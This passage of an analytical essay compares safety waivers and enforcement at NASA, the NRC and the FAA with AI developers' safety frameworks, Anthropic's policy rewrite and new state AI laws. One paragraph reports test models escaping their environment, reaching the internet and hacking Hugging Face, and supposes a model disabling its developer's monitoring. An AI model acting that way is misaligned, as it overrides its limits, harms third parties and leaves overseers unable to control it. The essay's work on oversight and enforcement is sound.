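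*Discovery* had about 300 waivers, down from about 6,000 when NASA lost *Columbia*, according to *Backstop*. The drop probably exaggerates the improvement, since *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* quotes Hale saying NASA had eliminated "clutter and out-of-date paperwork". The same article cites a newspaper's count of 1,672 waivers for flaws in critical systems, so the total depends heavily on what people count.

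The Return to Flight Task Group, which assessed NASA's response to the board, concluded that the reforms had added independent voices to waiver decisions. But a commentary in SpaceRef criticized NASA for endorsing the board's recommendations before working out which changes would reduce risk most.

During *Discovery*'s launch, a one-pound piece of foam came off a different part of the tank and missed the shuttle. Hale said NASA had wrongly thought it understood how foam came off, according to *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005). An independent approver can reject a weak argument but may not notice a mistake that all the engineers share.

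### Do waivers reduce silent deviation?

No published study seems to have measured whether people secretly break fewer rules once they can ask for a waiver. The closest evidence is probably Bourrier's observation that workers complied at two American nuclear plants where they could get procedures changed quickly, but those workers also faced strict discipline.

The number of waiver requests does not show whether waivers are replacing silent noncompliance. If requests double, workers may be disclosing shortcuts they used to hide, or they may be taking more shortcuts.

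A slow waiver process is unlikely to help much. The NRC estimates that each response to its information requirements for these notices takes 150 hours on average. A company will spend that long to keep a reactor running, but the mechanics at the coke factory would not spend half an hour fetching their equipment.

Suppose a waiver takes two hours to get and supervisors catch one secret shortcut in 50. Workers who will take the shortcut either way, and who care only about their own time, will ask for a waiver only if the penalty for being caught is equivalent to losing more than 100 hours. If the waiver takes six minutes, a penalty of more than five hours is enough. An aircraft's minimum equipment list makes asking quick, because the mechanic can look up an entry instead of arguing a new case. Even so, a crew could avoid a delay by not reporting the defect at all.

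### Do exceptions become precedents?

A waiver can also make a dangerous practice look acceptable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that accepting the foam loss before the November 2002 flight might have encouraged managers to reason the same way about *Columbia*. Before the *Challenger* disaster, the booster manager had likewise waived a launch constraint for flight after flight. A regulator that treats similar applicants alike will also find it hard to refuse a second applicant after granting the first a waiver.

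Silent noncompliance also sets precedents. New helicopter crews in Iraq, for example, learned to stay on the wrong radio frequency. Waivers at least leave a record, which allowed investigators to criticize the age and number of NASA's waivers.

Exceptions are most dangerous when people treat an earlier one as evidence for the next. Shuttles that had landed safely after losing foam gave NASA little information about what a large piece could do to a wing. The NRC makes this reasoning harder by requiring a plant to describe earlier instances of the same problem, and by refusing a notice of enforcement discretion if it has already rejected a license change for that problem on technical grounds. If the problem keeps recurring, the NRC can consider whether the plant agreed to seek a permanent change, which would get a fuller review.

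### What separates the working systems from NASA's

| System | Who approves the exception | How long it lasts | What happens if nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum equipment list | The regulator, in advance | Often 3, 10 or 120 days | The aircraft needs a repair before it can fly |
| Notice of enforcement discretion | The NRC, case by case | Usually five days or less | The plant must obey its license, even if that means shutting down |
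| Management of change | Someone the company chooses | A period the company sets | It depends on the company |
| NASA's waivers before 2003 | The shuttle program | Sometimes over ten years without review | The shuttle could keep flying |

The most important difference is probably that an airline that forgets a repair eventually cannot legally fly the aircraft, whereas NASA kept launching shuttles while its waivers aged and the foam investigation missed its deadline. NASA also put the burden of proof on the people who were worried. After foam hit *Columbia*, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers wanted them to first show that there was a danger, which they could not do without the pictures.

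Approval also has to come from someone who is not under pressure to meet the schedule, though it can be given in advance. Airline mechanics work from a list that the regulator has already approved, while NRC officials judge each request as it arrives. An escape clause in a company's own policy, like the one in Anthropic's earlier framework, lacks this protection if the company alone decides when to use it.

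Aircraft lists and NRC notices also mostly concern familiar equipment, and engineers can usually estimate the risk of doing without it for a few days. NASA did not know why the foam came off or how much damage a large piece could do. If it had required the kind of justification the NRC demands, it would probably have had to stop flying until it found out.

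## How should a regulator respond when a commitment proves impractical?

A regulator who finds that a company has broken a rule can excuse the company, punish it or change the rule. The best-known advice is to start with persuasion and become harsher only if the company does not cooperate. Tests of this approach partly support it and suggest that companies respond more to being watched than to the size of the penalty. The new laws on AI safety frameworks have few of the intermediate steps that this approach requires, and under California's law the company itself can change the rule.

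### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued in *Responsive Regulation* that most companies obey the law out of both fear and a sense of duty, and that either motive can prevail on a given day. John Braithwaite, a criminologist, had watched inspectors in nursing homes, and two of the more depressing homes he visited kept caring, at a substantial loss, for residents who had run out of money. When companies are thinking about money, they will exploit a regulator who only persuades, but a regulator who mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of managers who would have complied anyway.

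Ayres and Braithwaite recommended an enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator uses harsher measures only when milder ones fail. In their main example, the regulator starts with persuasion and then sends a warning letter. If the company still does not comply, the regulator moves on to civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's license and finally revocation. It returns to milder measures once the company cooperates.

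Persuasion comes first partly because it takes fewer resources than prosecution. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes every violation will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Frequent punishment also encourages companies to look for loopholes, which regulators then try to close with more specific rules. In industries where technology changes quickly, detailed rules soon go out of date, so a regulator who enforces them to the letter may be enforcing the wrong requirements.

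The severe penalties at the top matter even if the regulator hardly ever uses them. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. His impression, which was not based on measurement, was that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey as long as the 5 percent faced a credible threat.

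A severe penalty is not credible by itself. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite gives the example of a regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Everyone knows it will not do so over a minor offense, so minor offenses go unpunished. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, OSHA had the opposite problem, because its many tiny fines annoyed companies without frightening them.

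### The game between the firm and the regulator

The political scientist John Scholz modeled enforcement as a game, and Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce his example of a firm that emits sulfur. The firm can make a real effort to reduce pollution or do as little as possible. The regulator can overlook technical violations or enforce every rule strictly. Each cell in the table shows how much sulfur the firm removes in a year and the firm's costs for that year.

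| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes an effort | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator gets 25 more tons by being strict, regardless of what the other does. If both act on these incentives, the result is 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, which is worse for both than 100 tons at $2 million.

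The regulator and the firm can do better if they expect to meet again and the regulator plays tit for tat, starting out flexible and then copying whatever the firm did last time. A firm that evades once saves $1 million, but at the next inspection it faces a strict regulator and has to spend $4 million instead of $2 million to restore cooperation. Evading therefore pays only if the firm thinks the chance of another inspection is less than 50 percent. The same threshold applies to a firm that plans to evade forever.

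In the game, strict enforcement of a poorly suited rule can also be costly. The firm might invent a cleaner process that works better than the scrubber the law requires. A strict regulator would make it install the scrubber as well, and the firm would end up paying $4 million. A firm that expects this has little reason to look for a better method or to tell the regulator about one.

But every firm in this game can comply. If a firm cannot comply however much it spends, the threat of a strict inspection next year will not change what it does, though it may affect what the firm is willing to admit.

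### One requirement on its way up the pyramid

Suppose a regulator requires chemical plants to have an outside laboratory test their wastewater and to report the results within 24 hours. One plant's reports keep arriving after three days.

The inspector starts by asking why, and the manager says the laboratory takes three days. This may be true, but the manager would have a reason to say it even if it weren't, so the inspector calls the laboratory and checks how other plants manage. As with OSHA's missing saw guard, the inspector also asks whether the plant could meet the deadline for some of the tests and whether it has ever tried another laboratory.

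If no laboratory can finish in 24 hours, the rule is unworkable, and fines would mainly encourage plants to hide their delays. The regulator should amend the rule, perhaps by allowing three days for the full test but requiring a cruder reading at the plant every day, so that a serious leak would still show up quickly. Until the amendment takes effect, the regulator could give the plant a temporary written exception.

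The inspector might instead find that other plants meet the deadline by paying about $200,000 a year for a courier and a night shift at the laboratory, so the rule is costly but workable. The inspector then sets a date for compliance, sends a warning letter if the plant misses it, and then seeks a fine. If the regulator has a one-in-four chance of catching the violation each year, the fine has to exceed $800,000 to make evasion unprofitable. If the plant still refuses, the regulator can prosecute it or suspend its permission to discharge wastewater.

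The regulator might also decide that faster results are not worth $200,000 a year. It should then relax the deadline for every plant, because excusing only the one that complained would put the plants that had paid to comply at a disadvantage.

Finally, suppose the manager had been writing false dates on the reports. The regulator should punish this even if the deadline was impossible to meet, because it cannot learn which rules need amending if companies hide their violations. A manager who reported the problem before the inspector found it deserves much gentler treatment.

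Amending an unreasonable rule can increase protection. Ayres and Braithwaite describe research suggesting that compliance falls once a standard is strict enough to threaten firms' survival, since a firm that expects to break the rule anyway has less reason to limit the violation. But industries sometimes organize to resist rules that their members could follow.

### What the tests have found

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, noted that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. They asked Australian businesses how a regulator had treated them during an investigation and how they had responded. Hardly any described anything like tit for tat. Where it did occur, there was a little evidence that it changed businesses' behavior, but not their attitudes toward the law. A more conciliatory approach, based on repairing the harm through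 discussion, had clearer effects on attitudes than on behavior. The theory may work better than these results suggest, since regulators seldom followed it.

In another article, Parker and Nielsen used a survey of 999 large Australian businesses to examine how those businesses saw the country's competition regulator, the ACCC. The minority that saw it as both strong and fair had better attitudes toward compliance and managed it better. The survey cannot show which came first, because a business that already takes compliance seriously probably has more pleasant dealings with the regulator.

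The importance of a severe penalty has less support, and some of Braithwaite's own research counts against it. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 chief executives of small organizations that ran nursing homes and compared their answers with the homes' compliance records. Executives who thought inspectors were likely to detect violations complied somewhat better, but compliance did not vary with how likely or how severe they thought punishment would be. However, the penalties available to these inspectors covered a narrow range, so the study could not show whether a much larger penalty would have affected compliance.

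The study closest to the problem of AI frameworks is Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which examined companies that promised to regulate themselves. It used records from American industrial facilities that had to comply with the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement.

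The two American findings are broadly consistent. Compliance was better under close surveillance in both industries, while threats did little in one and may have done harm in the other. But neither study was an experiment, and facilities that promise to improve without being threatened may simply be more sincere.

### The aviation compliance program

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used a version of this approach since 2015, under what it now calls its Compliance Program. An inspector who finds a violation looks for its cause. If the cause was a flawed procedure, a simple mistake or a lack of skill, and the airline or pilot is willing and able to correct it, the inspector can arrange training or a better procedure instead of seeking a penalty. Intentional and reckless violations do not qualify, and the FAA can turn to legal enforcement if the airline or pilot does not make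 the promised correction.

AeroSafety World's *Risk-Based Decision Making* (2015) describes the change in attitude behind the program. United Airlines had missed a required check related to its thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft after landing and can be disastrous if they open in flight. Keith Frable, the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline, said that an inspector would once have grounded all 85 aircraft. This time he asked United to analyze the risk. Its engineers found that the missed check concerned a backup system and that a fault in it would not open a reverser. United checked four aircraft already parked overnight, found nothing wrong, and checked the rest in three days.

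The engineering analysis was a better reason for this decision than the four clean aircraft. If one aircraft in ten had been faulty, four chosen at random would all have passed about two times in three. Frable also insisted that the airline complete the checks quickly, so he relaxed the timing but kept the requirement.

Excluding intentional violations suits unworkable rules badly, because a worker who lacks the right equipment and improvises has broken the rule on purpose. Managers at United had assumed that staff kept damaging aircraft on the ground because they were complacent. The airline's auditors made 225 observations at 19 locations and interviewed staff who had departed from procedures, promising not to punish them. Complacency explained less than 5 percent of the damage. Some people had been in a hurry, some knew that supervisors tolerated the shortcut, and some had not had the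 materials they needed. An inspector who asked only whether a violation was deliberate could not have distinguished these cases.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has a policy of reducing penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations, except for repeat violations or those that cause serious harm. It can also recover any significant savings a company made by not complying. This is useful for costly rules, because a company gains nothing by breaking the rule for a few years and then confessing. However, the violations that companies have disclosed under the policy tend to be minor, and often concern paperwork.

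### Capture, inconsistency and harms that cannot wait

Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry. Cooperation develops most easily when a regulator deals with a few firms, sends the same inspectors each time and hires people from the industry. Frable's relationship with United had some of these features. He may have been right about the thrust reversers, but he was recounting his own decisions, with the airline's permission, and an outsider would have struggled to check them.

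Ayres and Braithwaite propose guarding against capture of the regulator by bringing in a third party, such as a trade union in workplace safety. This group would have access to the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and be able to sue if the regulator did nothing. It could be captured too, so they want rival groups to be able to take its place.

The pyramid can also lead a regulator to advise a company that apologizes but fine one that argues, even when both committed the same violation. Braithwaite found that a regulator's view of a company could depend on whether the manager it dealt with was reasonable or difficult. Some of this is deliberate, since the theory requires regulators to respond to a company's attitude. But a company with skilled lawyers may be better at seeming cooperative than a small firm that is doing its best. Published criteria and a right of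 appeal can limit this problem.

Regulators also have to find violations before they can respond to them. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) asked what theories such as the enforcement pyramid offer regulators that struggle to detect violations or cannot easily move inspectors to where they are needed.

The most serious objection to tit for tat concerns harms that happen only once. Under tit for tat, the regulator excuses the first evasion because it can respond in the next round. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a company $10 million but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that costs other people $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, ten times the saving. But 999 times out of 1,000, no accident alerts the regulator, and if one does happen, the company probably cannot pay for the damage.

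Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails in one-time encounters with firms that care only about profit. When an offense is too lucrative to deter, they would have the regulator close the company. But closing it after a catastrophe is too late, so regulators of very dangerous activities usually require permission in advance. For example, a nuclear plant that cannot meet the terms of its license must shut down unless the NRC agrees to an exception.

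### The rungs that exist for AI frameworks

AI frameworks resemble what Ayres and Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the government enforces them if the company does not. The AI laws provide for some enforcement but largely do not require a public body to approve the rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its framework or makes materially false statements about implementing it. A developer can still change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change.

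Under these provisions, a developer breaks the law if it quietly ignores a commitment it finds impractical, but complies if it rewrites the commitment and explains why. This holds whether the commitment was unworkable or only expensive. In the wastewater example, the equivalent would be letting the plant set its own deadline and fining it only for missing that deadline. The arrangement discourages concealment, which is important, but no official has to ask the inspector's question of whether the developer could have kept its commitment.

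New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, which is a limited form of the escalation in the enforcement pyramid.

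An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the studies of nursing homes and factories apply to AI companies, better detection of violations could matter more than a larger fine.

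A regulator's response depends heavily on what auditors can see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that published documents cannot establish whether a developer's claims are true, because many of the relevant details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. Brundage and colleagues also want to limit companies' ability to shop for a favorable auditor, and they warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise, as BP's audits partly had.

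The European Union has the most severe penalties. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice send framework updates to the AI Office and can use the code to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. If a developer violates the Act, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. California's fine is closer to those that Ayres and Braithwaite thought did more to annoy companies than to deter them.

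Penalties are irrelevant if the law doesn't cover an incident. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered California's disclosure or enforcement rules. The public learned of OpenAI's incident because the company chose to reveal it.

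In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law, which it had originally opposed.

OpenAI's request is a useful example of a company helping a regulator find a gap, in this case one that its own models had exposed. The requested change would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the company would not bear the burden alone. But OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, limited to conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face hack well, but it would apparently not cover a model that disabled its own developer's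 monitoring without touching anyone else's systems, even though that might be the earlier warning.

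## Were AI developers' safety commitments unworkable or only costly?

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, partly because it did not expect to meet the old version's later requirements. Some of those requirements were impossible to meet or had never been defined. But Anthropic could have kept the most important one, a promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, by accepting the risk of falling behind its competitors.

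### What version 2.2 required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, repeated the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy matched four capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

| Threshold | What the model could do | Required safeguards |
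|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to get and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protections against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state attackers |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program | ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic planned to define later |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had made the risk from misaligned goals acceptable |
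| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, and probably another written case |

If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If Anthropic then lacked the ASL-3 safeguards and had no equally effective stopgap, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

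The escape clause was in a footnote. If another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The clause had broadened over time. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

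### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's general promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards. It moved protection against theft by states into a list of industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. It also dropped the promise of a written case about misaligned goals at the AI R&D-4 threshold and merged the two AI research thresholds into one.

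Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, the officer responsible for the policy, the channel for anonymous complaints and a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body, must approve the report.

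An appendix keeps a narrower promise to delay. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. These conditions will rarely hold, because Anthropic seldom knows what its competitors are about to build, and the second promise lapses if even one competitor with such a model cannot make the argument.

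Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company can do that, so the clarification gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had worked with METR on the original idea for these policies in 2023. He wanted them to make developers work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He never saw a voluntary pause by one company as their main purpose. In his view, a policy creates urgency best when its goals are ambitious but achievable.

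His example of success is Anthropic's defense against jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving forbidden help. The defense needed work from many departments that had other priorities, and they cooperated because the goal was public and had the leadership's support.

The ASL-3 security goal worked less well. Some staff thought it meant stopping even skilled employees with permission to handle the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available, while others had an easier goal in mind. Anthropic concentrated on a few prominent measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave its network, and he worries that it neglected more ordinary security work. He argued that when people find a requirement unreasonable, they may try hard to satisfy its letter rather than its spirit.

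The later goals were out of reach. Staff generally understood them to include protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

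This also distorted the assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards would be ready. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

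Anthropic could have kept the old policy and invoked the escape clause when it had to. Karnofsky did not think this would obviously have been wrong, but he objected that staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, with achievable goals in the Roadmap and unachievable ones in the policy. He also doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone, because the evidence of danger would probably still be unclear. Anthropic had introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had invoked the clause then, other developers might have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

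Karnofsky was defending his own work, although his account of the pressure does not flatter Anthropic. A decision from the same month fits that account only partly. On February 10, Anthropic reported that ruling out that its models had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It still concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. Yet crossing it would have had mild consequences, since Anthropic already had ASL-3 security in place and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Either the judgment was correct, or something besides the fear of a pause made Anthropic reluctant to declare the threshold crossed.

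### Which commitments were unworkable?

| What Anthropic gave up | Could it have complied? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the most capable states from stealing the weights, if the highest levels required this | No, at least not alone | Technically impossible |
| Meeting the ASL-4 standards | Nobody could say, because Anthropic had not written them | Undefined |
| Protecting the weights from most state-backed hackers | Only by pausing or severely restricting its work, in Karnofsky's judgment | Possible by falling behind |
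| Pausing if its safeguards were inadequate | Yes | Possible by falling behind |

Only the impossible and undefined requirements were strictly unworkable, and the evidence that any were impossible is less clear than it looks. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it cited RAND, an American research organization, which calls SL5, its highest security level, "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the states that are best at hacking. But version 2.2 firmly required at most ASL-4 security, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4, RAND's next level down. Anthropic had said only that it might need stronger security than that.

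Anthropic's own choices made the undefined standards unworkable. It had postponed defining them, hoping to understand the risks better by then. It could have defined them to make compliance easy, but it recognized that this would have defeated their purpose.

Anthropic had found an unworkable rule in its policy before, on a much smaller scale. The 2023 version required tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous, leaving a sixfold margin for further scaling. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its methods could not estimate such a margin with confidence, and it dropped the requirement. It also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic did not know how to follow the margin rule, but it could presumably have met the deadline by testing more hurriedly.

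Anthropic could have followed its policy even if a safeguard was impossible, because the policy also covered what to do when safeguards were not ready. It could have stopped training more capable models, just as NASA could have grounded the shuttles. A long pause would probably have been very expensive, but it required no new technology.

Whether Anthropic could have paused and still done its job depends on what its job is. It could not stop for years and remain among the leading developers, but a pause might help if its job is to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic argued that a pause would not help, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be right, but it is a prediction about other companies, and Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation had not yet arisen.

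Anthropic had also been more optimistic in public. In version 2.2 of its policy, it said the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky, a senior adviser, had started pushing for a new approach three months before that version took effect, but outsiders who read the policy in May 2025 could not have known that he wanted to replace it.

### GovAI's three options

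Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three options. It could honor its pause commitment and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the third option, although their first reaction to the new policy had been rather negative.

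They still had reservations. They thought that without the commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company considered the danger serious, and a Risk Report that justifies a release despite high danger will not have the same effect. They worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. They noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

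Some of their suggestions would have demanded little of Anthropic, such as promising a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals, or requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. They also thought that if Anthropic believed only collective action would work, it should have pushed harder for regulation.

The new policy does not fully remove the temptation that Williams and Freund saw in the escape clause. Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. The company now has to explain the comparison and get its board's approval. This is closer to a proper waiver process, but nobody outside the company's own structure has to agree.

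### The critics' case

Some of the sharpest critics agreed that Anthropic should have abandoned the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called it "obviously unworkable" and said that Anthropic should never have published it, given what the company was trying to do. The policy was unworkable for a company determined to keep competing to build more powerful models. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop building them and campaign for a pause, but not merely because it once promised to stop.

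In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes Habryka at length and largely agrees. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, which he considers much better than breaking them silently or changing the policy just before a release. He still holds that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

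Both critics point to assurances from Anthropic's employees. Habryka recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that they were very clear and that the critic evidently had not read the policy. Mowshowitz and Habryka think such assurances helped Anthropic gain support and deflect criticism. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, added that people need to be able to rely on commitments when conditions are bad, not just when they are easy to make.

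Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had published the escape clause, but the clause applied only if another developer was ahead or about to catch up without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that under version 3.0, Anthropic may cross a threshold first. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, defended the new policy but conceded that the company and many of its staff, including himself, had shown poor judgment in making the old commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

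The critics' argument applies even if the old policy was unworkable. A company that promises something it cannot do should withdraw the promise, but it has still misled the people who believed it. If it faces no consequences, other companies will have less reason to be careful about what they promise. Mowshowitz thinks public anger was supposed to enforce these commitments. He suggests that Anthropic should now say what it "intends" to do and stop using the word "committed".

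### Do softer consequences make for franker assessments?

Karnofsky expected Anthropic to describe its risks more honestly once a bad finding no longer meant a pause. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress partly tests this. Under version 2.2 of its policy, a model would cross the AI R&D-5 threshold if a year of observed or projected progress equaled two average years from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated average progress at about 35-fold a year, counting better methods as though they were extra computing power, so two years of progress would be roughly 1,000-fold. The current policy uses a different baseline, but the threshold is still a doubling of the pace of progress, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling.

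In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, although the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which saw both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

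METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking it had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's wider assessment, which put Anthropic's progress at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

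Anthropic's statements changed within about two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for its stock market listing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

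These events give Karnofsky some support. Under the old policy, a similar finding would have required security that Anthropic did not think it could achieve without pausing or nearly pausing. Anthropic would have been under great pressure not to make that finding nine days before it went public. The August report contained other unwelcome news. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its automated misuse filters that it had overlooked for eleven months. Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it did not have to.

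But Anthropic understated the acceleration in August, almost six months after the softer consequences took effect. The threat of a pause was evidently not the only reason to play down a finding. A company may also want to reassure investors, customers or regulators, or to avoid telling competitors how fast it is moving.

Other pressures may also explain the later frankness. Companies can be held liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, and METR was about to publish its own conclusions. METR had also found the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report inadequate, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in response. As with the nursing homes and factories, scrutiny may have mattered more than the size of the penalty.

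That scrutiny had limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Readers learned METR's conclusions but could not check much of the reasoning. Zinner adds that Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

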